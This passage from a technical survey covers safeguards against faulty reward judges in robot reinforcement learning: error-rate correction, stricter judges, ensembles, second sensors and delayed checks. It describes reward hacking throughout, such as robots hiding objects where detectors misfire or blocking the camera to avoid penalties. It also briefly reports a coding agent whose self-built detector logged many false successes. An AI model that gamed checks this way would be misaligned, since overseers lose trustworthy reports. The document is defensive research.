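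In an experiment that Li and colleagues describe, a real robot arm's success rate at picking up and placing objects rose from 5 to 75 percent when a person gave the rewards. It rose to 50 percent with RoboReward and 10 percent with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robots. The gap between the person and RoboReward was smaller for opening a drawer, where the arm reached 90 percent with the person's rewards and 80 percent with RoboReward's.

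Designers tend to train on a judgement that takes little compute and add safeguards. Wan and colleagues point out that a training reward needs stronger safeguards than a program that sorts existing recordings. The sorting program's errors average out, but training pushes the system toward situations in which the score is wrong.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the designer knows how often the reward program errs, arithmetic can remove the average effect. Wang, Liu and Li (2020) developed such a correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. For a task that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, the corrected reward is

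r̂ = (r̃ − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

where r̃ is the perceived reward, ρ₊ is the false-positive rate and ρ₋ is the false-negative rate.

For example, the cup robot opened its gripper 200 times. The program reported a cup after 8 of the 150 failures and missed 10 of the 50 successes, so ρ₊ is 0.053 and ρ₋ is 0.20. After correction, each report of a cup is worth 1.27 points and each report of no cup is worth −0.07. The program reported a cup 48 times and no cup 152 times, so the corrected total is 50 points, which is the true total.

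Wang, Liu and Li tested the method on simulated control tasks and Atari games with artificially corrupted rewards. Agents trained on corrected rewards generally learned better. When the error rates were unknown, the program estimated them by collecting several rewards for the same situation and treating the most common one as true.

Correcting the reward for the detector's error rates doesn't change the best policy if those rates are the same everywhere and every episode has the same length, because the correction only shifts and rescales the reward. It is more useful when the designer knows separate rates for separate conditions. For example, if the detector misses half of the cups in a shaded corner and few elsewhere, a robot trained on the uncorrected reward learns to avoid the corner. Correcting for each area's error rates removes that incentive.

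The correction also magnifies noise because it divides by twice the judge's balanced accuracy, minus 1. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 has its rewards stretched by a factor of about 1.9. The 13 judges that Navasardyan and colleagues tested on the assembly recordings in FailBench had an average balanced accuracy of 0.52, which would mean a factor of 25.

The method assumes that the policy can't change the error rates. Suppose the robot learns to put a cup behind the bin, where the detector always reports a success. Each attempt earns 1.27 points, more than the average of 1 for a real success. Collecting several rewards for this situation wouldn't expose the error, because the detector would make the same mistake every time.

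A judge's error rate can also change when the robot is not trained on the judge's verdicts. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Li et al., 2026) examined a simulated robot that sometimes left an object hovering over a tray. Refitting the robot's controller on successes verified by the simulator raised its success rate from 66.8 to 97.0 percent. A fixed vision-language judge accepted 31.1 percent of the hovers as successes before the refit and 50.0 percent of those that remained afterward. A larger share of the remaining hovers were below the tray's rim, and in a separate test the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers there.

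Assuming no false negatives, a correction based on the old rate would have made a hover worth 0 points on average before the change and 0.27 points after it. The robot was still much better overall, because accepted hovers fell from 5.0 to 0.9 percent of all executions. A designer therefore needs to know both the share of failures that the judge accepts and the share of all executions that end in an accepted failure.

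### Making the judge stricter

Learned judges tend to accept failures more readily than they reject successes, according to the studies in Li and colleagues' survey that report the direction of error. One vision-language model accepted 61 of 101 failed runs. One safeguard is to require a higher score. *VLAW* (2026), which trains a robot policy alongside a model that predicts what the robot will do, found plain yes-or-no verdicts too optimistic. It therefore counted a recording as a success only when the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives.

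Gumbsch and colleagues made their judge stricter by rewriting its instruction, without changing a threshold. The task was to pick up a can and put it in its place. With the original instruction, a vision-language model accepted 26.1 percent of unfinished clips and all of the finished ones. A second model then looked at examples of these errors and suggested new wordings, and the program kept a wording if it raised

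true-negative rate + 0.01 × true-positive rate.

The best wording accepted no unfinished clips, but it recognised only 68.8 percent of finished ones. The score rose from 0.749 to 1.007. Recognised successes have a weight of only 0.01, so removing one percentage point of false positives raises the score as much as recognising every success, and a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00. The search could get stuck on such a judge, so the team ran the search ten times for each simulated task and kept the best result.

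Policies trained with rewritten instructions did better on simulated tasks, even though the rewriting reduced the average difference in reward between finished and unfinished clips from 0.739 to 0.688. If the errors were random, that reduction would have made training slightly worse. On a real arm that put a lid on a pot, the success rate with the rewritten instruction after about 100 episodes was 20 percent higher than with the original, and about equal to the rate with a hand-written success test. Rewriting probably helped because a policy can learn to repeat a false positive, while a false negative mostly slows it down.

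The zero false positives were measured on the same three demonstrations that the program used to rewrite the instruction. All the clips came from successful attempts, so the result covers cases where the robot hasn't finished yet, but not cases where it moves the wrong can. The program also fitted some instructions to the judge's mistakes. One instruction described a blue stick as red, apparently because reflections or the gripper's position caused the model to identify it as red. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction fitted so closely to a few demonstrations could fail if the visual conditions change.

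Raising the score threshold can't help when failures score as high as successes. In the arrangement of cubes where training went wrong, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks with the wrong cube than to correct stacks, so a higher threshold would probably have rejected more correct stacks than wrong ones.

A threshold can also go out of date. Conformal prediction sets a threshold or margin by measuring a judge's errors on cases with known outcomes and choosing a value that covers, say, 95 percent of them. This coverage is guaranteed for later cases only if they come from the same pool. Wan and colleagues note that training a policy on the judge changes the pool, so a margin that was right at the start may become wrong. Continuous recalibration can restore the guarantee, but only for average coverage over a long run.

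### Retraining on the policy's mistakes

A designer can also update the reward classifier as the policy changes. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) repeatedly retrained a classifier during policy training to distinguish a person's examples of success from whatever the current policy produced. In their simulated tasks, this generally worked better than a classifier trained once in advance.

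An ideal classifier of this kind gives a picture the score

p / (p + q),

where p is how often such a picture appears among the examples of success and q is how often the policy produces it. If the robot starts leaving cups behind the bin, and the examples contain no such picture, p is 0 and the score falls to 0. The error loses its value as soon as the policy begins to exploit it.

However, the policy's real successes are also labeled as failures in the training data. Once the robot produces successful pictures as often as they appear among the examples, p equals q and a success scores only 0.5. The method also works only when successes and failures look different in the pictures. If a cup behind the bin looks exactly like one inside it, both get the same score, and retraining lowers both.

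Current training with a person in the loop often uses a simpler version. Johannsmeier and Narang collected near misses before training, including parts that were only partly inserted or sat at an angle. A person held down a button whenever the camera showed a success, and the program treated all other frames as failures. The classifier trained on these frames stayed fixed while the policy trained, although the person kept correcting the robot's movements. The policies succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of final trials on four assembly tasks. Johannsmeier and Narang credit the near misses with reducing false positives, but they didn't compare the classifier with one trained without them.

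The evidence from learned reward models is similar. When Schroeder and colleagues left failed attempts out of their model's training data, policies exploited the model more often. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a vision-language judge rewarded success on three tasks with a real robot arm, replacing a person's key press. The person had to intervene less as the success rate rose. With RoboReward, which struggled to distinguish near successes from real ones, the person had to keep intervening and the success rate did not reliably improve.

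Retraining on local data may help only in the environments that data came from. Li and colleagues describe RoboJev, a judge trained further on 52,598 records of robot episodes. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2 percent on new recordings from an environment that also appeared in its training data. On recordings from other laboratories and robots, its AUROC was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 that the same model scored before the extra training.

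A success detector built from a small set of labels can make results much worse. In another case from the survey, a coding agent built its own detector using sixteen episodes. The detector reported 699 successes, 91 percent of which were false. Each report ended the attempt and was stored in the agent's memory as fact. That run scored 4.6 percent, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent.

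Designers can look for the classifier's errors before the policy finds them. Li and colleagues report that one project had an agent try to break newly built simulations using only actions that the robot could perform. The agent found a real defect in about three quarters of 25 simulations. These were faults in simulators, but a similar search could supply a classifier with examples of false successes before the policy begins training. After each retraining of the classifier, the program should also rescore its stored experience, as the PEBBLE method does, or the policy will keep learning from the old false rewards.

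### Ensembles and limits on optimisation

An ensemble is a group of models that judge the same behaviour. A pessimistic reward subtracts a penalty when they disagree, for example

average score − standard deviation.

Suppose the reward is the average of three models' scores minus their standard deviation. If the models score a picture 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.67, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the reward is 0.34. If all three mistake a half-hidden vase for a cup and score it 0.9, the standard deviation is 0 and the reward is 0.9. This penalty for disagreement doesn't catch an error that all the models share.

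The benefit of requiring several models to agree therefore depends on why they err. If each of three models accepts 1 percent of failures, and their errors are independent, all three will accept the same failure only once in a million. But if all three wrongly accept a cup behind the bin, requiring them to agree doesn't catch the error. Models that share a camera, training pictures or an underlying network are likely to share some errors.

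Most of the direct evidence comes from language models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were trained separately from the start than when they differed only in the last stage of training.

The robot experiments suggest that requiring two reward models to agree might prevent some false rewards, but not when both models make the same mistake. Robometer and RoboReward both gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, so using the lower of the two scores would probably still have rewarded it. In the bowl task, only RoboReward reported false successes, so requiring both to agree might have prevented most of the false rewards. However, the two models scored different training runs, and nobody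 tested them together in these experiments.

Asking one model the same question in several ways is a form of ensemble that takes fewer resources. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reworded the instructions for 613 recordings of robots. GPT-5.1 rated the attempt a failure under one wording and a success under another for 15.3 percent of the recordings. Averaging over wordings could reduce this noise, but the model would still receive the same pixels each time.

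Designers can also limit how far training exploits an error, even an error the judges share, by using a KL penalty, MONA's short planning horizon, or early stopping. These limits can also hold back useful learning, as early stopping did in the drawer experiment.

To decide when to stop, Wan and colleagues propose a panel of judges that the policy never trains on. At intervals, the designer calculates

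gain according to the panel / gain according to the training reward.

Suppose the training reward rises from 0.40 to 0.80 while the panel's score rises from 0.38 to 0.48. The ratio of the panel's gain to the training gain is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25, so only a quarter of the improvement appears in the panel's score. Studies of language models have found gains that did not appear in independent panels' scores, and the gap grew as training continued. Wan and colleagues, whose search ended in July 2026, found no such measurement for robots. Like an ensemble, a panel can miss an error that its members share with the training judge, because the ratio then stays near 1.

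### Adding a different sensor

A different kind of sensor is less likely to make the same mistake as a camera. A scale under the bin could show that the bin holds the weight of two cups when the tracker has counted three. But the scale couldn't distinguish the blue cup from a white one of the same weight, and the robot could learn to press on the scale.

Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, compared joint-motion data with camera images on two simulated tasks in which a two-armed robot had to pass a cube from one arm to the other or put a peg into a socket. Bedi varied the objects' positions and friction so that some attempts failed naturally, then kept 500 episodes of each task that the robot's own check had marked as successful. According to the simulator, 238 of the cube episodes and 159 of the peg episodes had failed.

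Bedi then trained two detectors to find these false successes. One used 39 statistics about the speed of the arms' joints, and the other used only the object's position and visible area in the final picture. Bedi tested each detector on 150 new episodes.

| Task and data | False successes caught | Real successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, joints | 97% | 98% |
| Cube, camera | 99% | 99% |
| Peg, joints | 65% | 81% |
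| Peg, camera | 94% | 99% |

If the same rates held for all 500 peg episodes, the joint detector would cut the share of false successes among accepted episodes from 32 to 17 percent, and the camera detector would cut it to about 3 percent.

The results from the arm's joints are probably too optimistic. A failed cube transfer changed the load on the arm, which made the failure easy to detect. Some of the other differences in joint speed were about one part in a thousand, and the simulator had no sensor noise to hide them. In the peg task, the controller also used the peg's true position to steer towards it, so the arm's movements contained information that a normal policy wouldn't have.

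The robot's own check already used joint data, so the study shows how well a camera can correct a joint-based check, but not how well joint data would correct a camera that has identified the wrong object. Joint data would do little to distinguish two cups of the same shape and weight, because the arm moves in much the same way with either.

How a program combines evidence also matters. Li and colleagues showed vision-language judges clips of robots losing progress, along with a false log line indicating progress. Judges that had been right switched to a wrong verdict 10 to 35 percentage points more often after the false line than after a neutral one. A warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect. Comparing separate verdicts from each sensor avoids this problem because one source can't influence how the judge reads the other.

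### Withholding the reward and checking again

When a program can't identify which cup is in the bin, it can withhold the reward until it has more evidence. It might move the camera for another look, as a robot using recovery planning does, or request help from a person. Wan and colleagues describe KnowNo, which lists the actions that might be right and requests help if more than one remains. ThriftyDAgger requests help when a situation looks unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a fixed limit on the number of requests.

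A second look can help considerably. In one test that Li and colleagues describe, a coding agent wrote programs for simulated flying robots that handle objects. When the feedback didn't show whether an attempt had worked, the agent wrote another program to move the camera or test a possible cause of failure. It completed 75 percent of the tasks, compared with 32 percent when it saw only the final result. False claims of completion fell from 25 to 5 in 60 trials. The agent was not training a policy on a reward, so nothing in the test encouraged it to avoid a second look.

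False alarms also do harm because they trigger extra resets. Another study in the survey calculated that even a monitor that caught every failure instantly would do more harm than good with a false-alarm rate above 2 to 3 percent. A real monitor with a 7.25 percent rate did worse than no monitor. Human judgment is also an imperfect reference. When three users reviewed the same 30 computer-generated robot tasks, they approved 80, 63 and 41 percent of them.

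Checking only ambiguous cases misses confident errors. The detector that mistook a dining table for a bench was confident, so its score would not have triggered a check. During training, a policy would tend to shift from false successes that trigger a check to ones that don't.

A robot can also benefit from the delay. Suppose touching a vase carries a five-point penalty, but the program withholds it while the arm blocks the view. If the program never applies the penalty later, the robot can avoid it by leaving its arm in the way. If the program applies it 50 steps later, and γ is 0.97, the penalty is worth only 5 × 0.97⁵⁰, or 1.1 points, at the moment of contact. With cups the incentive is reversed, because a delayed point is worth less to the robot. It therefore has an incentive to choose placements that the program accepts immediately, whether they are clearly right or confidently misjudged.

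The designer can remove the benefit of delay by crediting the final result to the step when the event happened. If the vase is still hidden at the end of the episode, the program could record contact, which would give the robot a reason to clear the view. Random checks would cover confident errors, because the robot couldn't predict which episodes would be checked. If a person reviewed 2 percent of episodes and a false success earned 1 point, the penalty for a detected false success would have to exceed 49 points for cheating to lose points on average (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 49 = 0). These conclusions come from calculations. The studies above did not train a policy that could delay or avoid its checks, so they do not show how strong the incentives would be in practice.

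### Which errors each safeguard covers

The table summarizes the evidence for the six safeguards. A dash means that none of the studies described so far tested that pair, though other researchers may have. Of the 36 pairs, 24 have a dash, including every pair for lost identities and unfamiliar objects. For lost identities, the best evidence supports the separate belief records that Mininger and Laird used, which are not in the table. For wrong objects, the best evidence supports Luo and colleagues' method of putting the other objects back in the images.

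| Error | Correcting with error rates | Stricter judge | Retraining or hard examples | Ensemble or limit | Second sensor | Withholding and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Helped in simulation | – | – | – | – | – |
| Failed or unfinished task accepted | – | Helped in simulation and on a real arm | Helped in simulation | – | Helped in simulation | Helped in simulation, without a reward |
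| Wrong object | – | Scores couldn't separate similar drawers | Used on a real arm, effect not measured | Stopping early also reduced successes | – | Worked in demonstrations, without a reward |
| Lost, duplicated or merged identity | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Unfamiliar object | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Blocked or altered view | – | – | – | Short planning horizon prevented one exploit | Second camera used on a real arm, effect not measured | Arm moved aside before the check, effect not measured |
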